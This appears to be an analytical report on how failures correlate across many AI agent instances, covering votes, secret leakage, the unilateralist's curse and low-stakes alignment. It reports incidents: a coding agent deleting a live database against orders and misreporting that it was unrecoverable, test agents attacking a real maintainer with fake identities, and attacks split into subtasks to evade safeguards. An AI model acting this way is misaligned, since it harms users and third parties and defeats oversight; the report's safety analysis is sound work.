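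The theorem doesn't settle the case of a majority, because the damage from extra wrong votes compounds up to the threshold and overlaps after it, so one has to calculate the risk. In the firm's example, perfect correlation lowers the risk when the threshold is five deviants or fewer and raises it when the threshold is six or more, which is far below a majority. If the per-agent rate were above one half, correlation would help the vote, because independent voters would almost certainly get it wrong.

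An average-member result keeps the same expected value, with 0.1% of the work worthless in every case, but it becomes less predictable. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average for members with a pairwise correlation of ρ:

Var = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As the population grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if failures are uncorrelated, but never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ if they are correlated. In the firm, the standard deviation of the share of worthless work is 0.1 percentage points if the instances are independent and 2.2 points if half of their failures are shared. With shared failures, nearly every job goes as well as it would with independent instances or slightly better, but about one in 2,000 produces nothing useful.

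The same formula gives an *effective number* of members, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand-member committee is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

These results suggest that different structures need different repairs. Suppose half of the firm's failures come from a shared cause, and the firm removes it. The risk of a wrong majority disappears, but the chance of a leak falls only from 39.40% to 39.37%. To protect the key, the firm has to make individual instances fail less often on their own or give the key to fewer of them.

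Making agents more alike to protect a secret would be a mistake. The comparison holds the per-agent rate fixed, but a new shared weakness usually raises that rate. If attackers discover a message that makes every copy publish its keys, both the leak and the wrong majority become more likely. The low risk for perfectly correlated instances also applies to only one job. Over 1,000 jobs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of the shared event, the chance of at least one leak is again 63%.

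### How closely AI agents fail together

Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch, which is one sign that instances of a model are not independent. In other experiments, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to create something impressive, and more than half built either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also failed in similar ways. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to cheat, the agents settled on one strategy and all cheated at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic infers that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. The experiments support this, but they do not yield a value for β, because a shared name or project is not a failure.

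In their main experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues had one agent hand its work to another and used software with fixed rules to check whether each had met its requirements. When both agents ran on the model Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second on 37.2%. The table compares the results with those expected if the agents failed independently.

| | If independent | Observed |
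|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| At least one agent fails | 62% | 40% |

The same data show both halves of the reversal. Fitting the beta-factor model to these figures gives a β of about 95%. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, gives values between 0.5% and 10% for devices such as sensors and control units.

Part of the association may have arisen because the second agent received the first one's mistakes. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a strong association when the agents never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one agent reduced the association, but choosing that model from a different company did not reliably reduce it further. With models from two companies, both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks where at least one failed.

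Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain can be harder to catch with a second copy of the same model. Beaumaster and Schrater had models read transcripts of Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another hints, and infer how each player would interpret a hint. Three copies of a model judged the same player. The table covers players about whom the transcript contained evidence.

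| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three are wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three are wrong, observed | 16% | 9% |
| Number of independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The stronger model is wrong about a third as often as the weaker one, but all three of its copies are wrong together more than half as often as the weaker model's three. When one sample from Opus 5.5 misread such a player, the other three samples did too in 78% of cases. In a separate run at maximum reasoning effort, the model used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text it processes), but its copies shared their errors just as much.

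Different models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those models are now old, but newer ones are not obviously more diverse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that the number of companies or model families in a system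 may overstate its diversity.

The effect on votes can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a best-member structure would have done very well if there had been a way to tell which model was right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models judging text was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more such models could never raise this above about 2.6.

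An operator may not notice a shared error, because it looks like agreement. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign. This is sensible for a vote, though one would expect competent voters to be unanimous on an easy question.

Some results are more encouraging. Tunctürk and colleagues had three different models read safety information about chemicals, and a majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single model failed. If the models had failed independently, two would have been expected to fail together in about three runs on the harder substances, but this never happened. Tunctürk and colleagues call this weak evidence about correlation, because there were only nine substances and each model's failures clustered on a few of them. In the Hanabi experiment, three members of a team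 of four different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, the best of the four. The mixed team was less accurate on average, however.

People make correlated errors too. Programmers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 independently written programs, which failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had proposed in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two studies in 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and also found many shared failures. Beaumaster and Schrater found the same pattern when people labelled images, where three readers were all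 wrong 39 times as often as independence predicts.

Difficult inputs also explain much of the correlation between copies. In the Hanabi data, a statistical model that took account only of each player's difficulty and each AI model's accuracy predicted 4 to 11 times as many joint errors as independence would. The more accurate AI models shared more errors than this statistical model predicted. Replacing some copies with other AI models can reduce those extra shared errors, but not the errors caused by questions that are hard for every model.

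Most of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes on tasks that models often get wrong. An agent that leaks a key once in a thousand jobs may do so for other reasons. Other copies probably won't repeat the leak on the same day if it came from an unlucky random choice of words, but many probably will if it came from a hidden instruction in a document they all read. The value of β depends on the kind of deviant act and on what the instances have in common, so a figure from Hanabi or a law exam is only a reason not to assume that β is zero.

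### When nobody knows the rate

Even if every copy makes its random choices separately, the copies still share a per-agent rate that the operator doesn't know exactly. Suppose the firm has tested a new model and thinks there is a 90% chance that its rate is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 0.91%. The average rate, weighted by these chances, is 0.1%, as before.

If the rate is low, the chance that at least one of 1,000 instances leaks the key is 9.5%. If it is high, a leak is almost certain. Weighting these two chances in the same way gives an overall chance of about 19%, far below the 63% the firm would get by putting the average rate into the formula. If the firm used the most likely rate instead, it would get 9.5%, about half the overall chance.

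The unknown rate acts as a common cause because all copies share it. If the firm sees one instance deviate, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the model has the high rate rises from 10% to 91%, and the expected rate for each of the other copies rises from 0.1% to 0.83%. The failures are positively dependent, meaning that seeing one raises the probability of others, even though no instance influenced another.

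In general, if *p* is uncertain and all *n* copies share it, the chance that all deviate is the average of *p*^*n*, which is at least as large as the *n*th power of the average *p*. Beaumaster and Schrater use this inequality to explain why accurate models can still fail together. If a model's average error rate comes from a few cases that it nearly always gets wrong, extra copies help little with those cases. The chance that none deviates, the average of (1 − *p*)^*n*, rises in the same way, so the reversal holds here too. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the beta-binomial model for correlated votes, a standard version of this idea in which the shared rate can take any value between 0 and 1.

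The correlation between any two instances in the firm's example is only 0.007, yet the chance of a leak falls from 63% to 19%. In the beta-factor model, the same pairwise correlation would leave the chance at 63%, because it would come from a very rare event that affects every instance rather than from doubt about the ordinary rate. Measuring how often pairs of agents fail together is therefore not enough to predict what a thousand of them will do.

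The safety of a vote depends on whether the shared rate could exceed one half. Both rates in the example are well below that, so the majority remains safe. *Odds Law* proves that as a committee grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that some shared factor makes the typical member more likely to be wrong than right. If the firm assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a job containing an input that fools most copies of its model, the risk of a wrong majority stays at about 1 in 10,000, whether the firm runs a thousand voters or a million.

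## Leaked secrets and irreversible acts: when one member is enough

A result has a worst-member structure when any member can carry out the harmful act with its own access, nothing can stop the act from causing the result, and nobody can undo the result. An operator can try to remove any of these conditions, but partly removing one may only make the harm less likely without changing the structure.

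### Access, barriers and recovery

The firm with 1,000 instances could cut the key into two halves and give each half to 500 instances, so that a leak of the whole key would need a deviant in each group. If the instances deviate independently at the usual rate of 0.1%, the chance that both halves get out is still about 15%, because 500 instances hold each half. If only one instance held each half, the chance would be one in a million.

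The firm could also add a barrier, such as a filter that checks everything the instances send out. A filter that stops 99% of attempted leaks lowers the chance of a leak from 63% to about 1%. But one attempt that gets through is still enough, so with 100,000 instances the chance would be back at 63%. These figures assume that the filter misses leaks at random. If it always misses a key with spaces between the characters, every instance that writes the key that way will leak it.

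How the harm adds up depends on whether it can be repaired. If each deviation takes an afternoon to repair, two deviations take two afternoons, and the firm can expect to lose one afternoon per job. If nobody can repair the damage, the first deviation may do almost all the harm, and the second adds little.

Replacing a leaked key or restoring a deleted file from a backup can limit the harm, but a patient whose genome has been published can't get a new one, and a commander can't take back an order to fire once the weapon has fired. Many cases lie in between because recovery takes time. A leaked key works until someone notices the leak and revokes the key, so a leak on a Friday evening may do much more harm than one on a Monday morning.

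### Leaks from a team of four

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured how often a team of agents gives away a secret. A planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor worked in sequence, each on a different open model with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each agent could read what the earlier ones had written. The team worked with the files of a simulated company, which contained 40 secrets such as passwords. The 2,000 tasks ranged from ordinary requests to explicit attempts to extract a secret, and a task counted as a leak if the team's final output contained any secret.

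Without defences, the team leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of the tasks. The rate varied little with pressure, from 70.4% on the mildest tasks to 73.5% on the most aggressive. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the arrangement itself causes much of the leakage, because a secret that one agent fetches stays in the text that all later agents read.

The researchers describe the risk with the at-least-one formula. If the four agents were equally likely to leak and did so independently, each would need about a 27% chance of leaking to produce the observed rate. But the agents were far from equal. In a smaller set of leaks traced from agent to agent, the secret first appeared in the researcher agent's output 54% of the time, in the coder's 23%, and never in the planner's or the executor's. Limiting what the researcher agent can open would therefore probably help more than removing the planner.

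Tapwal and colleagues also varied the length of the pipeline from one agent to four. They report that the leak rate rose with each added agent, but give no figures for the shorter pipelines. They argue that the true risk is, if anything, higher than the formula suggests, because an agent that repeats a secret makes later agents more likely to repeat it. This effect would produce more copies of the secret, but it can't raise the chance that at least one agent repeats it, because it starts only after one agent has done so. It does matter for their measurements, because they counted a leak only if the secret reached the final output.

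The experiment also compared defences. The table shows some of them, with two ways of measuring what still got out.

| Defence | Leaked secrets per task | Tasks with at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.52 | 71.2% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 7.58 | 49.3% |
| Presidio, a tool that finds personal data | 3.01 | 65.8% |
| Classifier trained to recognise leaks | 2.49 | 19.2% |
| detect-secrets, a scanner for passwords and keys | 0.45 | 43.3% |
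| PRISM | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The scanner removed 96% of the leaked secrets, yet 43% of the tasks still leaked something. The trained classifier let through more than five times as many secrets as the scanner, but they came from fewer than half as many tasks. A firm that looked at the average number of leaked secrets would choose the scanner, while a firm that could not afford a single leak would choose the classifier. (The classifier has a serious drawback of its own, since it altered 62% of the outputs.)

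PRISM, the researchers' own defence, monitors each agent as it writes. It stops the agent when the text starts to look like a password or key and the model's next piece of text becomes unusually predictable. With PRISM, no secrets leaked in this test. When the researchers removed the signals that require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models often lack, secrets leaked in 1.4% of the tasks in a smaller test.

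The 71.2% rate comes from small models on synthetic tasks built to cause leaks. It shows that leaks can be common even when nobody presses for them, but it doesn't predict how often a current model would leak a secret during ordinary office work.

### Who counts as an outsider

Adding agents can make leaks rarer or more common, depending on who is allowed to see the data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each model handled every scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. Each scenario included a private record, typically with 29 fields, of which the task needed about three. The table gives the share of runs in which private data appeared where the task did not require it.

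| Where the data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Two agents reveal less of a patient's private information in the final answer than one agent does. But they leak more overall if we also count the coordinator sending the worker a diagnosis that the worker doesn't need. El Yagoubi and colleagues count such messages because systems store them, and an attacker or a service provider may be able to read them. Part of the increase follows from the design, since a single agent has no other agent to send messages to.

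A message inside the system is also easier to contain than a published document, because the firm may be able to delete it before any outsider reads it. The main effect of the message is that every agent that receives the diagnosis could also reveal it.

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained private data. The paper describes these as 41.7% of violations, which understates their share. Only 68.9% of the runs had any leak, so checking only the final outputs would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak.

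The models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put private data in 3.3% of its final outputs and 28.1% of its internal messages, while Mistral Large did so in 47.5% and 96.2%. All five models date from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of barriers is probably more lasting. In a separate test, a filter on the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. A similar filter between the agents cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but it also lowered task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the agents sometimes needed the data it removed.

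In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with two, four, seven and ten agents, connected in different ways. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. If each agent had added an independent chance of a leak, the share should have risen steeply with the number of agents. A likely explanation is that all the agents ran on the same model, so a scenario that led one of them to disclose something usually led the others to do so too.

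The number of agents did affect who received the data. With two agents, there was no added agent to receive it. When four agents could all message one another, private data reached an added agent in 46% of the scenarios without an attacker. The rate was about the same with ten agents, at 45%. The highest rate, 52.2%, came from a hierarchy of seven agents under attack. The choice of software for connecting the agents had a larger effect than any of these factors, changing the leak rate by a factor of up to 150.

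### Secrets that escape in pieces

A secret can also get out gradually, without any one agent stating it. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied chains of two to five agents, each with its own private information. They measured *mutual information*, which is zero if an agent's output reveals nothing about the private information and grows as the output reveals more. With a Llama model answering medical questions, mutual information rose from 0.49 in chains of two agents to 1.05 in chains of five.

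Asif and Amiri also prove a limit on what can escape. If agent *i* in a chain of N reveals at most εᵢ about its own private information, and the agents' private information is independent, then

information revealed by the final output ≤ Σ 2^(N − *i*) · εᵢ, for *i* from 1 to N.

With the same ε for every agent, the limit for the chain is 3ε with two agents and 31ε with five. A strict limit on each agent therefore doesn't guarantee an equally strict limit on the chain. But the chain's limit is a worst case, and it grows about tenfold between two agents and five, while the measured leakage only about doubled.

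It is unclear how often such pieces add up to a whole secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram examined 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither agent had the secret, and found no pair whose combined information revealed it. But they cite earlier work by Patil and colleagues in which an attacker reconstructed private facts by combining harmless answers from several agents.

Harmful tasks pose a similar problem. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a hacking group used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for separate agents. The safeguards judged each subtask separately and did not recognise the attack. In such cases no single member is enough to cause the harm, and a search for one badly behaved agent may find nothing.

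### A deleted database and a rejected piece of code

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it still had the access it needed to make them. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit responded by automatically separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that customers rely on.

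The deletion met two of the three conditions, since one agent could do it and nothing prevented it. The data could be recovered, so the result was an unpleasant interruption rather than a permanent loss. An operator who had believed the agent's account of the damage might have lost the data for good.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described a more serious case in its *Incident Report* (2026). Agents running on seven models attempted a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. In ten of those runs, they took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

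The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Getting the code into the project required two members, the agent and a maintainer willing to approve it, so this was not a worst-member result. By contrast, the agent could send messages to strangers without anyone's approval, and those messages could not be taken back once read.

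The incident is weak evidence about rare exceptions among well-behaved agents. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, so the behaviour was fairly common under these conditions. The conditions were unusual, however, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it entirely unsurprising that agents in this position attacked real targets.

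AISI points out that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

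### Good intentions and noisy judgement

One member can be enough to cause harm even if every member means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but decide independently whether to act. If any member can act alone, the group will act too often, because it acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

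A historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, but in the mid-nineteenth century the country still had almost no wild rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, give a simple model. An act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(d) is the probability that the error is at most *d*, then for a harmful act

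P(a given agent acts) = 1 − F(−V).

With this as the per-agent rate, the at-least-one formula gives the chance that somebody in the group acts.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares a harmful act (V = −1) with an equally beneficial one (V = 1) under four rules.

| Who has to favour the act | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
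|---|---|---|
| A single agent, deciding alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of 11 agents | 85% | practically always |
| A majority of the 11 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| All 11 | practically never | 15% |

No agent in the model is biased, so the errors cancel out in the group's average. But the largest of 11 errors averages about 1.6, so the most optimistic agent typically values the harmful act at about +0.6. The bottom row shows the reverse problem. If everyone has to agree, as when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group usually misses a good opportunity.

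Copies of one AI model would share some of their errors. If half the variance of each error is common to all 11 agents, the chance that at least one carries out the harmful act falls from 85% to about 56%, and the chance that a majority is wrong rises from 0.4% to about 9%.

The unilateralist's curse is milder if the group can undo the act. Bostrom and colleagues note that the group still wastes resources on repairs, and that members who disagree may keep reversing one another's decisions.

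### Conformity and its critics

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which a member who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to achieve this.

- Members can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impossible if they don't know of one another, or if the information is itself the dangerous thing.
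- Each member can allow for the fact that its own decision matters only if everybody else has decided against acting. In practice, this means setting a higher bar. In a version of the model where the true values of possible acts also follow a standard normal distribution, the best bar is an estimate of 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.
- Members can leave the decision to the group, an institution or one designated person, whatever they privately believe. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

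With four agents, raising the bar to 1 cuts the chance that someone carries out the harmful act in the table from 50% to 9%, while the beneficial act still goes ahead 94% of the time. But to set the bar, an agent has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and one instance among thousands may not. Deference is easier to arrange for AI agents than for people, because an operator can enforce it through permissions. Permissions also restrict an agent that an attacker has tricked, which good reasoning about the curse would not do.

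Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer model predicts side effects, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. In this report's terms, such a decision lacks a worst-member structure because later checks can prevent the harm. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three.

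Others question whether more conformity would help. In *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) suggests that people may already conform about as much as they should, without knowing why. If so, adding a conscious rule to the instinct could make them too cautious. This argument may not apply to AI agents, whose tendency to conform depends on their training. Conformity can also spread bad behaviour. Anderson recounts that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

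*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often wrongly treat the curse as a general flaw of collective action, since agents who know they are fallible would act cautiously and largely avoid it. This caution is close to the higher bar that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, so the two papers disagree mostly about how to describe the problem. The practical question is whether AI agents allow for their own fallibility without being told to.

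*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting without the group's consent has mostly been beneficial. The essay points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The model can't settle the question because it assumes that members' errors cancel out on average. If most of a group shares a prejudice against a good idea, a majority vote will block it, and only someone who ignores the majority can put it into practice.

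The objection is strongest for warnings. A rule that discourages agents from acting alone could also deter the one agent that notices a forged invoice from reporting it. An operator can avoid this by letting any agent raise an alarm or pause a job, but letting none publish or permanently delete anything on its own. A person can dismiss a false alarm and restart a paused job. However, if 1,000 instances can each pause the work, one overcautious instance may keep it from ever finishing.

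## Averages, votes and quorums: when one member is not enough

Averages and votes can protect a population from its worst member, but only under certain conditions. They can also overrule a member that is right.

### Decisions that matter little one at a time

In some settings, an operator needs only good average behaviour. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Sorting a firm's documents is low-stakes if the firm can easily find and re-sort the misfiled ones. Trusting an agent with the key to the firm's archive is not low-stakes, because the agent can give the key away in a single decision.

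The condition also requires that developers have time to collect new data and retrain the model before its mistakes add up to something irreversible. If the firm starts to receive a new kind of contract and the model misfiles it, the errors continue until the developers retrain the model on the new contracts. Each error does little harm, so the whole episode does little harm too, and the developers don't have to foresee every difficult case.

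Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose an AI system makes T decisions, and no single decision can change the value of the outcome by more than D. Let L be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the system on the results of a given decision. The goal is for the system to fall short of a perfectly aligned one by no more than about

D · L · √T.

If the firm's agents make a million decisions worth at most $1 each, and the delay is 100 decisions, the limit is $100,000 (ignoring constant factors), or 10% of the $1 million at stake. After 100 million decisions, it falls to 1% of the total. But if a single decision could cost $10 million, the limit for a million decisions would be a trillion dollars, which is too high to be reassuring.

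D · L is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it. A firm that replaces one instance with 1,000 makes about 1,000 times as many decisions in the same week, so L grows unless retraining speeds up. A task that is low-stakes for one agent can therefore stop being low-stakes when a large population does it.

Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also warns that a low-stakes world can still go badly, because conditions could deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people don't understand well enough to correct.

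### Condorcet's jury

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, then the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers) and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

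A secret ballot does not make votes independent in this sense, because jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead them all. Requiring independence only among cases with the same evidence repairs the theorem, but then each juror must be right more often than not whatever the evidence, including when a witness who seems honest is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because if cases are described in enough detail to make the votes independent, some of them will almost inevitably mislead most voters.

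Suppose that 90% of cases are ordinary and 10% are misleading, and that each juror is right 70% of the time in ordinary cases and 30% of the time in misleading ones. A very large jury will be right in almost all the ordinary cases and wrong in almost all the misleading ones, so it will be right about 90% of the time, compared with 66% for a single juror. Adding more jurors will not raise its accuracy above 90%.

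Claims about the reliability of AI committees often depend on the assumption that members fail independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI agent company Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that a vote among five agents cuts a 5% error rate to 0.11%, and that using up to 13 agents cuts it to 3.4 errors per million. But if a tenth of each agent's failures came from events that made all the agents fail together, as in the beta-factor model, five agents would fail about 0.6% of the time and 13 would still fail about 5,000 times per million.

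Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how far the votes of real models depart from independence. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Repeated votes by one model were so similar that a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. Open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6 in their underlying judgements. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, if voters with that correlation are each right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would reach a wrong majority about 14% of the time.

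Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They were right on 91% of those questions, but independent voters of the same ability would have been right on 99.99%.

### The vote counter can fail too

The chemical safety experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues shows what a vote can add and how it can still fail. The European Chemicals Agency lists hazard statements for each substance, with codes for dangers such as flammability. An AI agent had to read an image of the agency's page for a substance and return the codes, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole list. Three models each read the pages for nine substances, ten times per page. Server errors spoiled three of the 270 calls, leaving 267. The system then kept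 each code that a majority of the models reported.

The table gives the failures and a range for each system's failure rate in use, assuming that 80% of substances have several hazard statements. The ranges cover different starting assumptions but not the uncertainty from testing so few substances.

| System | Failures in the test | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
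| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, if the counter fails 0.1% of the time | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, if the counter fails 5% of the time | – | 8.3–10.8% |

The estimates for the vote combine the three models' separate results and assume that the models fail independently. The actual vote failed once in 90 runs, and an estimate from those runs alone gives a range of 1.2% to 5.0%. By either estimate, voting protected the system against its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If the two weaker models make the same mistake, they outvote the stronger one. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances rather than runs, they could no longer distinguish the vote from the best model. Gemini's failures all concerned one substance, and Qwen's concerned three.

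The last row of the table shows the effect of an unreliable *voter*, the engineers' name for the part that counts the votes. If the voter fails with probability *v*, and at least two of the three models fail with probability *w*, then

P(system fails) = *v* + (1 − *v*) · *w*.

The voter and the group of models form a series system, which fails if either one fails. Adding models or using better ones can reduce *w*, but the system will still fail at least as often as the voter does. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the system would be hardly more reliable than Gemini alone.

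The actual vote failed once, because of the combining rule. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and with only two models left, the rule required both to report a code. Qwen left out one code, so the system lost it. With all three answers, Qwen's omission would probably have made no difference. The case supports Tunctürk and colleagues' advice to test the combining rule like any other component, including how it handles a missing member. They also suggest passing disagreements to a human reviewer, though the reviewer can fail too.

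*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recommends comparing a vote with the best single model, because a firm that decides against voting still has to choose a model. The paper's panel was 0.2 percentage points better than its best member on one set of questions and 6.5 points worse on another. A vote is more attractive when the firm doesn't know which model is best, because voting limits the damage from choosing badly.

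### When the minority is right

A vote or an average reduces the influence of a lone member, whether that member is a saboteur or an expert. Suppose four agents rank 15 items and the group averages their rankings. If one agent puts an item in 15th place and the other three put it in 5th, the average is 7.5. With eight agents, seven of whom put it in 5th, the average would be 6.25. The larger group is safer if the lone agent is trying to mislead it, but less accurate if that agent is the only one that knows the answer.

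Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found both effects in teams that were free to organise their own discussion. In one task, agents imagined a crash landing on the Moon and ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One agent, the expert, had the official reasoning about every item. Across three tasks of this kind, the teams' rankings had 59% to 82% more error than the expert's, even when the others knew who the expert was. Teams of eight did worse than teams of four or two.

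The transcripts suggest that compromise is one reason. In one discussion, the expert explained that the spacesuits already controlled temperature, so a heater was of little use. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse. But when Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the result hardly suffered. These experiments used small models from 2024, so newer ones may defer to experts more readily.

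Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of stronger models 100 questions from each of five tests. The table compares the teams with their best single model and with a perfect team, which would give the right answer whenever any member had it.

| Test | Team | Team told who the expert was | Best single model | Perfect team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
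| SimpleQA | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a perfect team. On four of the five tests, they were at most two percentage points behind the best single model, a gap too small to mean much with 100 questions. When the researchers told them which member had the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but an operator rarely has that information.

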